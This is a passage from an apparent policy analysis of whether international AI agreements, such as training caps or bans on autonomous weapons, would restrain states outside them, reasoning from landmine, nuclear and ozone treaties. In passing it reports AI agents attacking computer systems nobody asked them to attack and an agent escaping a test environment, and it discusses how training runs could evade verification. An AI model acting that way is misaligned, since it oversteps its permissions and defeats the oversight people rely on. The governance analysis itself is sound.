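30 × s > 10

that is, when parties account for more than a third of its market. Each new party raises s for everyone still outside, so holding out becomes more expensive as the treaty grows. The first states to join have to have other reasons, and here the United States and the European Community, which dominated the market, had already decided to cut back.

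South Korea, whose exports of cars and appliances were growing, joined in 1992, and the trade restrictions seem to have been an important reason. Taiwan is a better test because its political status prevents it from joining. It has still followed the treaty's timetable for phasing out the gases, largely to protect its exports. This is a clear indirect effect that the formal chain would leave out.

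The restrictions were only one reason that every UN member eventually joined. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined within two years. Substitutes were also becoming available, which lowered the cost of giving up the gases. The restrictions also work only if customs officers can identify the goods. In 1993 the parties decided that it wasn't feasible to ban goods made with the gases but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them.

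### What an estimate can borrow

None of these studies gives a general rate of indirect effect, and averaging them would be meaningless because they measure different things, such as killings, ratifications and paperwork. But they give some indication of which channels to take seriously. The table also includes the studies of mines and treaty exits discussed earlier. A plus sign means more restraint or cooperation, and a minus sign means less. The last column rates how well the evidence supports the sign, regardless of the size of the effect.

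| Channel | Finding | Sign | Does it reach non-parties? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and supply | Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions | + | Yes, including Taiwan, which couldn't join | Fairly strong, but one treaty that also paid states to join |
| Wish to bring a treaty into force | Baccini and Urpelainen: new car standards before ratification | + | Only signatories that want the treaty | Moderate, for one kind of treaty |
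| Watching enforcement | Davis and Li: third parties to disputes report more | + | No, all are WTO members | Moderate for reporting, weak for compliance |
| Watching enforcement | Jo and Simmons: fewer government killings when the ICC is more active | + | Perhaps, but not estimated separately | Weak |
| Following other states | Campbell and colleagues: one ratification prompts others | Mostly +, but − among neighbours | Yes, by turning them into parties | Weak |
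| Status rewards | Nielsen and Simmons: almost no rewards for ratifying | About 0 | Implies that staying out costs little | Moderate, for human rights treaties |
| Aid and domestic politics | Jo and Simmons: no clear effect without ratification | About 0 | No | Weak, because much of the data is imputed |
| Penalty for leaving | Schmidt: members ratify fewer agreements with a state that left | − for cooperation, + for staying in | No | Moderate |
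| Advantage to the unbound side | Jo and Simmons, Gleditsch and colleagues: rebels behave worse when their government joins | − | Armed groups only | Weak, though two studies agree |

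## Whether an AI agreement would have such effects

Trade restrictions have the best record of changing the behavior of states outside a treaty, while shaming has worked much less consistently. How far an AI agreement could use either depends on what it restricts. This section uses two possible rules as examples. A *training cap* would bar developers from training a model beyond an agreed level of capability until they show that their safeguards are adequate. A *ban on autonomous weapons* that select human targets would outlaw weapons that find and attack people without a human choosing each target.

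### Six conditions from the earlier cases

A calculating government goes ahead with a weapon when B > K + p × s, that is, when the benefit exceeds the cost of building it plus the chance of exposure times the penalty. The earlier cases suggest six conditions that tilt this calculation towards restraint:

- Visible harm raises s. Campaigners against mines had photographs of people who had lost legs.
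- A clear line also raises s. Because the test ban covers every nuclear explosion, a government can't argue that its own was an acceptable kind.
- Low value to the user keeps B small. Many armies could do without mines until they faced a long land war.
- Substitutes lower B further. Some armies replaced mines with devices that a soldier sets off, and West Germany had American protection instead of a bomb.
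- Observable breaches raise p. Seismometers around the world pick up a large nuclear test, whereas chlorine is hard to trace, and Syria came to rely on chlorine.
- Suppliers inside the treaty raise K. India accepted inspections of its civilian reactors because it wanted uranium and equipment that the main exporters had refused to sell it.

These conditions come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so it isn't surprising that they fit. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth drew up a similar list from a longer history of weapons bans in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). In their account, success depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, how clearly the agreement defines what is banned, whether states can verify compliance, and how hard the agreement is to secure. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because they studied many of the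 same cases.

| Condition | Mines | Nuclear weapons | Training cap | Ban on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, thousands of casualties a year | Yes, from 1945 and from test fallout | Very little yet | Yes, but few can tell whether software chose the victim |
| Clear line | Yes | Yes for a test, less so for a programme | No agreed measure | Partly, since human control comes in degrees |
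| Low value to the user | Usually, but not in a long land war | No | No | No |
| Substitutes | Devices that a soldier sets off | An ally's protection | Smaller models, other training methods | Remotely piloted drones, unless the enemy jams them |
| Observable breaches | Yes, mines stay in the ground | Tests yes, secret programmes often not | Data centres yes, training runs no | Seldom |
| Suppliers inside the treaty | Little use, because mines are easy to make | Helped | Could help a lot | Little use, because drones are easy to make |

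### Drawing the line for a training cap

AI companies have already started to argue about where to set limits on AI. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

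They did suggest a metric, *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of writing. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers often quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which is about 2.08 in this example. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

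Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not capture what a model learns in the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

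Kaplan also thinks that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. If he is right, this substitute could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced, whereas the usual substitute for mines left the land safer for civilians.

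In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate how much progress would continue despite such a limit. When the underlying model's perplexity stayed the same, capability still grew 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit that everyone obeyed would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

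Counting the computing power used in training has similar problems. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China were assuming that more capable models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, often far fewer.

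Outsiders could also find a breach hard to catch. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 100,000 of them need about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations and about three days for one a tenth of the size. Satellite images can reveal a data centre that big but not what it is computing, and a three-day run would be easy to hide among ordinary work. Anthropic's figures include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it hasn't released. Outsiders know that the November model scores well above the company's best public one only because Anthropic published the scores.

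The closest parallel is a uranium enrichment plant, where inspectors have to go inside. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, with *embedded evaluators* from outside bodies who have the same access as employees. Amodei has committed his own company, Anthropic, to this. But a state that stays outside an agreement has no duty to admit anyone, so p would be lowest in the states where stigma is the only restraint.

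In the best-known AI incident so far, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei concedes that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that a similar but more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage within 6 to 12 months. Governments can act on a forecast, as they partly did over the ozone layer, but that treaty also used trade penalties to influence outsiders. A forecast alone is a weak basis for shaming a government that doesn't believe it.

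That government would also be giving up a lot. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither nuclear weapons nor mines offered the prospect of comparable revenue.

### Autonomous weapons and the stalled talks in Geneva

A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, because it attacks whoever steps on it and no human chooses the victim. The campaign against autonomous weapons can therefore use the law requiring armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, as the campaign against mines did. Governments that oppose a ban accept that law, so critics can hold them to it. No comparable older law supports a cap on AI training.

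The use of autonomous weapons would be harder to prove than the use of mines. A drone that selects its own targets may be the same aircraft as one whose pilot selects them, running different software. The wreckage may not show whether the pilot or the software chose the target, and the army can always say that a human approved the strike. An army could also break a ban quickly. Finland needs until 2028 to start making mines again, but an army that has tested autonomous targeting could switch it on the day a war starts to go badly.

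A state outside a ban on autonomous weapons would be most tempted to use them when its remotely piloted drones are being jammed. These drones need a radio link, which both sides in Ukraine have put great effort into cutting. Software that can finish an attack without the link is valuable exactly when piloted drones fail. Since the mine ban gave way in the same kind of war, a ban on autonomous weapons would probably restrain outsiders mainly in smaller conflicts.

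Negotiators do not yet have a text. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but they did not commit to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

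Supporters of the mine ban faced the same obstacle in the same forum in 1996, and they left to write their own treaty. The seven countries could do the same. But Britain's backing in 1997 may have helped set off the cascade of support for the mine ban. This time, two EU diplomats named Britain among the states resisting binding rules, along with Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. A treaty without these states and Russia would leave out many of the armies most likely to field the weapons.

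The timing favours the campaigners. Activists say that armies have used drones that pick their own targets in a few conflicts, but no army has deployed them widely. The same Convention produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them. But armies had little use for blinding lasers, whereas the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

### What scholars take from arms control

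People who see arms control as a guide for AI mostly start from the nuclear treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats nuclear policy as a satisfactory template, arguing that even enemies can both gain by removing the weapons that make a crisis unstable. But it concludes that humanity can't yet achieve AI arms control safely, and it proposes research to change that. Nuclear arms control has also weakened, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

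Others doubt that states could verify an AI agreement well enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that where formal verification looks intractable, scholars turn instead to norms, transparency measures and communities of experts. Matthijs Maas, for example, used the nuclear record to argue in 2019 that arms races are not inevitable and that small groups of experts can help stop them.

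If governments only fear being caught, the deterrent effect of stigma depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that chance is 5% and the penalty is 100, so the expected penalty is 5. Doubling the stigma raises it to 10, while raising the chance of exposure to 50% raises it to 50. Norms are therefore a poor replacement for verification for such governments. They could replace it if decision-makers, or the scientists who would have to do the work, believe that the conduct is wrong or too dangerous. That is probably the best argument for expert communities. Soviet and American physicists had some success in persuading their own governments, and AI has a similar community, though many of its members now work for the companies that a cap would restrict.

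### When the state outside is the one in the lead

More than 50 countries have produced landmines, so a treaty that most of them joined had some effect even without the great powers. By contrast, only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. A third of the world's states, which Finnemore and Sikkink estimate is enough for a norm cascade, could adopt a training cap even if none of them had a frontier developer. If either the United States or China stayed out, S, the share of the risk under the parties' control, would be much smaller in the formal chain, and the treaty's indirect effects would depend on its influence on that one government.

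That government would also have a lot to gain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If a cap stopped American companies and Chinese ones kept their pace, the lead would be gone in about seven months. If the United States stayed outside and China joined, the American lead would grow. Either way, the treaty would make staying out more attractive, as treaties do when a weapon is most useful against a rival that lacks it.

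AI differs from both mines and nuclear weapons in one way that favours restraint, which is that an uncontrollable system endangers the state that builds it. Suppose a government values being first at 100 and a loss of control at −1,000, and thinks the chance of losing control is q. It goes ahead if

(1 − q) × 100 > q × 1,000

that is, if q is below about 9%. A government that raises its estimate from 5% to 15% would stop, even if nobody could detect its programme or would condemn it. This gives campaigners a way to move a non-party that the mine campaign hardly had, since changing a government's mind about the danger would be enough.

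Fear of an AI catastrophe gives a government the most reason to hold back when a treaty has already stopped its rival. A government that expects its rival to build the same system anyway might suffer the catastrophe whatever it does, so it has less reason to hold back. Governments also tend to trust their own caution more than their rivals'. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official could make the same argument about American companies.

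### Chips as leverage

Supply is easier to restrict under a training cap than under the mine ban. A handful of firms design and make advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The United States has already used this concentration. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls left gaps at first. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market until the United States tightened the limits a year later, and Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

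The controls limit supply without relying on a norm, since they can affect Chinese companies whether or not the companies agree with them or feel ashamed. It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed these companies. Chinese models have trailed American ones, but they might have done so anyway. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's o1, despite training it on the weaker chips.

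Washington adopted these controls without an AI agreement, so the pressure they put on Chinese companies can't be credited to one. An agreement would add only the effect of any controls it extended, tightened or led other suppliers to copy. It could even reduce the pressure, because China might ask for chips in return for joining. Amodei, by contrast, wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls".

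The leverage also weakens over time, because a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and models that need less computing power are harder to block by restricting chips. It also depends on who stays outside. A coalition that included the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make defection very expensive for China, especially if Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, cooperated as it did over ozone. If the United States stayed outside, it is hard to imagine the rest of that coalition cutting off American companies. Supply controls don't provide comparable leverage over autonomous weapons, because small drones use cheap parts and the targeting software can run on modest chips.

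### Where the work would go

A cap might push some AI development into states outside it. No cap exists yet, so nobody has measured this leakage, but three things could move there.

*Computing power* is the easiest to move, as the renting of foreign data centres showed. Suppose a cap frees 100 units of computing power. If companies in party states use 80 of them to serve customers and run smaller experiments, and sell the other 20 to developers elsewhere who train above the cap, leakage is 20%. If each of those 20 units is twice as dangerous there, the treaty loses 40% of its benefit. Leakage could be quite small, because demand for running existing models is high and would soon put the freed chips to use. A rule against supplying non-parties would reduce it further, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did for ozone-depleting gases.

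Researchers could leave for places where they can still work on the strongest models. A few dozen key researchers might matter more than a large shipment of chips. Many have families, visas and company shares that tie them to where they are, and some favour slowing down, so a country that adopts a cap might lose fewer of them than the field's ambition suggests.

*Firms* could train abroad through a subsidiary or move altogether. A treaty that covered a company's conduct everywhere could stop the first but not the second. A milder version of the problem arose in September 2026, when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. OpenAI says that it did so "at a real competitive cost", and presumably some of what it lost went to companies that didn't pause.

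There is also an opposite effect, which was small for mines and nuclear weapons. Companies behind the frontier learn from the leaders' published methods and train their models on the output of stronger ones, a practice called *distillation*. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have less to copy and might slow down without wanting to. This could cancel some of the leakage, though probably less as the followers get better at doing their own research.

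### Who could carry a norm across borders

One reason for hope is that AI companies depend on employees who can carry norms from one company to another. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Kaplan and Amodei. Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible because the companies compete for the same small group of people. It should be weaker for Chinese companies,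 which share fewer recruits with American ones.

Events since July look a little like the start of a norm cascade. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Altman and Elon Musk welcomed his plan. Altman also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The proposals from OpenAI followed, and Kaplan's reply accepted the idea of limits and disputed only the measure. But Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei had all signed the July statement, so some of this is a small group repeating a view it already held. A company may also like limits that bind its rivals. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

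Investors helped the effort against landmines when funds in states party to the mine ban treaty sold their shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering. But mines were a sideline for that company, whereas a training cap would limit an AI company's main product. Investors who bought its shares hoping for rapid growth would be more likely to lobby against the cap than to help enforce it.

Public opinion is a more promising source of pressure, at least in some countries. Polls by the Pew Research Center in 2023, 2024 and 2025 found about half of American adults more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten more excited than concerned. An American government that refused to join an agreement might therefore face some pressure at home, though people concerned about AI may not want a treaty. International surveys generally find people in much of Asia more excited about AI than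 people in Europe and North America. Chinese citizens also have few ways to press their government about AI.

In China, what the leaders think matters more, and there are signs that they take the danger seriously. At a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A year later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

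All of this happened without an AI treaty, and none of it limits what AI models anyone trains. A government gives up little by signing a warning, and may hope that other countries will slow down first. A Chinese limit on Chinese companies' training would be better evidence if it were adopted when those companies had the chips to go further.

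## Whether indirect effects belong in the estimate

The formal chain sets every indirect effect to zero. The argument for replacing that zero with a number has four premises:

1. An estimate should count every consequence of the choice it informs.
2. Treaties change conduct that the formal chain leaves out.
3. The change is large enough to matter.
4. People can estimate it better than by assuming zero.

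No estimate can count every consequence, and one with five factors is easier to check than one with nine, so it makes sense to leave out small effects. But the formal chain chooses what to leave out by legal status, which has little to do with the size of an effect. For example, a non-party with half the world's advanced chips would matter more than a hundred parties with none.

A sceptic can explain most of the changes in conduct without the treaties. Some non-parties stopped laying mines because their wars ended, and Sweden gave up pursuing nuclear weapons before the NPT was in force. But a few cases, such as Taiwan's phase-out of ozone-depleting gases, are hard to explain without a treaty.

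An AI agreement could also affect outsiders even if it created no norm, since companies that copy the leaders might slow down with them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, expects Chinese companies to slow down for this reason and because the algorithms they could steal would be worse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan for an international body to certify that states meet common standards. It compares the plan to the EU's AI Act, which keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the EU market. If parties closed their markets to uncertified countries, companies in countries outside the agreement would have a commercial reason to comply.

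Indirect effects may be too small to include in some estimates. For landmines, the best guess was an effect on one non-party government a year, and possibly none. But they matter more when the formal chain gives a small value, as it often does. Suppose a treaty has the worked example's compliance and effectiveness, and also cuts the non-parties' risk by 5%. If the parties control 60% of the risk, that cut adds about 10% to the formal chain's value. If they control only 20%, it adds 57%. Indirect effects therefore matter most when a great power stays out, which is also where the evidence for restraint is weakest.

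The claim that people can estimate indirect effects better than by assuming zero is the hardest to defend, since no study gives a general rate. But a rough guess is better than zero if it is likely to be closer to the truth. If restraint probably lies between 0 and 10%, a guess of 5% is wrong by at most 5 points, while zero could be wrong by 10. If the effect is as likely to be −10% as +10%, zero is the best single estimate. So the claim holds fairly well for trade restrictions and supply controls, where the evidence at least gives a direction, but hardly at all for shaming a great power.

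### The formula with the missing terms

The expanded formula is

reduction in risk = R × { a[ q·c·e + q(1−c)·v + (1−q)(s − l) ] + (1−a)·n }

Here a, q, c and e are the formal chain's A, S, C and E. I use q in place of S because s now stands for restraint by non-parties, whereas in the earlier inequalities s was the penalty for being caught. If v, s, l and n are all zero, only the formal chain remains.

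| Symbol | Meaning | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| R | Risk with no treaty and no attempt at one | Double counting, if the figure already allows for some coordination |
| a | Chance that the treaty enters into force | Motivated reasoning, because it is a guess too |
| q | Parties' share of the risk | Double counting, if late joiners also appear in s |
| c | Share of the parties' risk that lies with those that comply | Double counting, because it already contains stigma |
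| e | Proportion by which the rules cut that risk | Uncertain sign, if the treaty collapses |
| v | Proportion by which the treaty cuts the risk from parties that break it | Double counting, if e already averages them in |
| s | Proportion by which it cuts the risk from non-parties | Motivated reasoning by advocates |
| l | Proportion by which leakage or backlash raises the risk from non-parties | Uncertain sign of s − l, and motivated reasoning by opponents |
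| n | Proportion by which a failed attempt cuts the whole risk (negative if it raises it) | Uncertain sign, and motivated reasoning on both sides |

A leakage rate has to be converted before it can be used as l, because l is a share of the non-parties' own risk. In the worked example, a 25% leakage rate added 0.53 points to the non-parties' 4 points of risk, so l is about 13%.

The formula also adds up shares of a risk, which works only when R is small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that anyone who builds such a system, anywhere, threatens everyone. Suppose two developers each have an independent 55% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the combined risk R is about 80%. Stopping one of them completely lowers the risk to 55%, a reduction of 25 points, but the formula would give 40. At R = 10% the error is negligible.

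### Counting the same restraint twice

A compliance rate from past treaties already includes parties that obey only out of shame, so a separate bonus for stigma would count them twice. To avoid this, put each act of restraint under one symbol, according to the state's legal position:

- If a party obeys the rules, its restraint goes into c and e, whatever its motive.
- If a party breaks the rules but holds back somewhat, the part it holds back goes into v.
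- If a non-party holds back, that goes into s, and moves to q, c and e if the state joins.
- If the treaty never enters into force, all the restraint that the attempt produced goes into n.

The adjustments a figure needs also depend on how it was estimated. Fuhrmann and Lupu compared all NPT parties with non-parties, so their result averages in the parties that cheated, and anyone using such a figure for c × e has to set v to zero. This kind of comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. In the earlier example where the comparison showed an effect of 1 point instead of 9, adding 8 points for the non-parties would still leave the parties' improvement 8 points too low.

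An estimate of R, the risk without a treaty, can already reflect the possibility of one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the survey answers behind its 10% figure allow for the possibility of international coordination, so the risk without any coordination is presumably higher. An analyst who used the raw answers as R would undervalue a treaty, because those answers already subtract some of its benefit.

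### When the sign is unknown

Leakage and backlash may outweigh restraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) simulated a leading country that slows down while a rival six months behind keeps racing. The simulation borrows a pessimistic scenario in which the leader alone, at full speed, would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. It also assumes the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

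| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader | Caused by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly danger reaches a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of its computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |

The ceiling cuts the leader's part by 18 points and raises the rival's by 34, which is leakage of nearly 190%. Part of the rival's increase arises only because a catastrophe that the leader doesn't cause leaves the rival more time to cause one. But the total also rises by 17 points. The ceiling and the rule about older models slow the leader mostly near the end, so the rival catches up when the systems are most dangerous. The limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period.

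Gan also found a large effect in the other direction. If the rival keeps going after the leader finishes, a 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. If the rival adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the same pause lowers it from 94% to 47%. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, but they suggest that the sign of s − l depends heavily on what the rules restrict and whether safety research crosses borders.

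The computing power that builds up during a pause is another unsettled case. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if an agreement broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no agreement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives an offsetting benefit. A developer that resumes with more computing power gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster, which can reduce exposure by more than the pause added.

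Which effect is larger depends on whether the danger comes mainly from time spent at each stage or from speed itself. Speed seems the bigger worry after a broken agreement, when rivals are racing and have little time to fix problems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly argues that ineffective pauses can use up political will and a leader's head start, though its author still thinks a naive slowdown is probably better than nothing. The parties themselves cause this kind of harm, so it belongs in e, which should cover the years after a collapse and can be negative.

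When it is unclear whether indirect effects help or harm, it is better to include them with a range that extends below zero than to leave them out, which would hide the possibility that a treaty does net harm.

### Numbers that can rescue a weak case

An advocate who dislikes the formal chain's answer can change it by adding a term that nobody can measure. In the worked example, the treaty was worth 0.42 percentage points. Suppose a campaign for it is worthwhile only at 1 point. To reach 1 point using s, the advocate would have to claim that the treaty removes 73% of the non-parties' risk, which few people would believe. Using n, the advocate need only claim that a failed campaign lowers the risk by about 7%. An opponent can cancel the original 0.42 points by claiming that a failed campaign raises the risk by about 5%.

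The term n is the easiest to abuse because neither claim about it sounds extreme. It strongly affects the estimate because the treaty fails in 80% of cases, and its effect grows as the chance of adoption falls.

Leaving out the indirect terms would not solve the problem, because a motivated analyst can change *a* instead. A better safeguard is to publish the formal chain's result separately and to write down each indirect term, with its evidence, before multiplying anything. Harms should meet the same standard of evidence as benefits. If the decision changes only when *n* is included, readers should know that it depends on a guess.

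### Having a treaty and trying to get one

T is the part of the formula in square brackets. The value of having a treaty in force is R × T. The value of trying to get one is R × { aT + (1−a)n }, which includes n because an attempt can fail.

A government deciding whether to ratify a finished text wants to know what having the treaty would change, so it should exclude from s anything the campaign has already achieved.

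A donor has to decide whether to fund a campaign that may fail. ControlAI guesses that $50 million a year would give a 10% chance of a ban and $500 million a 30% chance. Suppose that R is 10% and T is 21%, as in the worked example, that nobody else is campaigning, and that a failed campaign raises the risk by 2%. The first $50 million then reduces the risk by only 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.21 if failure were harmless. The next $450 million reduces it by 0.46 points, slightly more than the 0.42 if failure were harmless, because it also makes failure less likely. A harmful n therefore weakens the case for starting a small campaign but strengthens the case for expanding one that is already running. This assumes that a big campaign does no more harm than a small one when it fails, which is doubtful.

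There is a little evidence about n. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, but no pause followed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, list the letter among the expert warnings that they think triggered quick political action, including an American executive order on AI safety that October and the Bletchley Declaration in November. The timing fits, but ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and could have caused the same alarm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

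The signatures are also a poor measure of support for a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the letter as a compromise that nobody really supported, signed by people who wanted to back one of the positions on either side of it.

We can also think about n by asking what would happen instead of a treaty. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario published in July 2026, recommends a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reports how likely Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, thinks we are to avoid a takeover by AI systems if the United States tries each path from early 2029. Five of the scenario's authors also estimated how likely each path is to happen.

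| Path | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Verified deal with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of Chinese projects | 50% | 8–15% |
| American regulation alone | 45% | 8–25% |
| Voluntary slowdown by the leading company | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race | 25% | 25–50% |

The deal is worth 47 percentage points compared with a race. Compared with all four other paths, which average about 35% when weighted by the midpoints of their odds, it is worth about 37 points. A failed campaign could also change which of those paths happens. One that moved 5 points of probability from a race to American regulation would be worth 1 point even without a deal. Moving probability to sabotage instead would also improve the takeover figures, but those figures leave out the higher risk of war.

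The authors' odds for the deal differ by a factor of five. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who wrote up an interview with another of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for that deal or something like it. That uncertainty about *a* directly affects the value of trying, and it would remain if the indirect terms were all zero.

### What published models include

No published expected-value model of an AI agreement seems to have separate terms for v, s and n. In the closest models, two states each decide whether to restrain themselves.

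Roussel and colleagues calculate when a state would rather pause than race to superintelligence, assuming that a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose two states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure how much capability they need. The formulas imply that a state whose rival has paused will also pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the rival is racing, the threshold rises to 8.9 times.

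The model has no non-parties, but the two thresholds show how an agreement could affect one. A non-party whose figure lies between 1.6 and 8.9 would race against an unrestrained rival but pause once a treaty had stopped that rival, so s would be positive. A non-party below 1.6 would race even then. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more players to later work, and expect extra players to make restraint less likely.

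*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines whether states would stay in an agreement. It treats 1.5 as a reasonable upper limit for the value of winning a race, where keeping what one has is worth 1, and concludes that a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 on winning before defecting made sense. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of defecting at those odds is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, just above the value of cooperating. This result is relevant to c but provides little information about states that never joined.

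Gan's model includes time, which the expanded formula leaves out. Two countries pause together, but their computing power keeps growing, so each month a cheater would need less time to reach the frontier. In the main example, cooperation makes sense for both until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, it never makes sense for both. The simulations of a rival that keeps racing come closest to estimating s and l, but they model one country holding back without an agreement, and the game about the agreement has no third country.

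*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* outlines how to build a utility model of the most important states but discusses the considerations only in words, without a calculation. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses an economic model and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is optimal in most of its scenarios. However, it focuses on spending in general rather than on agreements, and its answer depends on how effective the spending is.

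Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* include indirect effects without listing them. His 72% is a judgement about how the whole world would turn out, so it already covers non-parties, secret projects and countries that cheat. Adding a bonus for norms to that figure would count indirect effects twice.

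## How to put numbers on indirect effects

Since no published model has separate terms for v, s, l and n, anyone who wants to include them has to work them out from other treaties. The evidence is thin enough that two careful people would get different answers, but if both follow the same steps they can at least see where they disagree:

1. Choose comparable treaties before looking up how each one turned out.
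2. For each treaty, estimate how non-parties behaved and how they would have behaved without it.
3. Take away whatever other causes explain, such as wars that ended.
4. Adjust for the ways in which AI differs from the earlier case.
5. Subtract leakage.
6. State a low, a middle and a high value.

Treaties chosen for comparison should work through the same channel as the AI agreement, even if their subject differs. An AI agreement that relied on shame would resemble the mine ban, and one that relied on chip controls would resemble the Montreal Protocol. The comparison should also include disappointing treaties, because starting from the most famous norm biases the estimate toward success.

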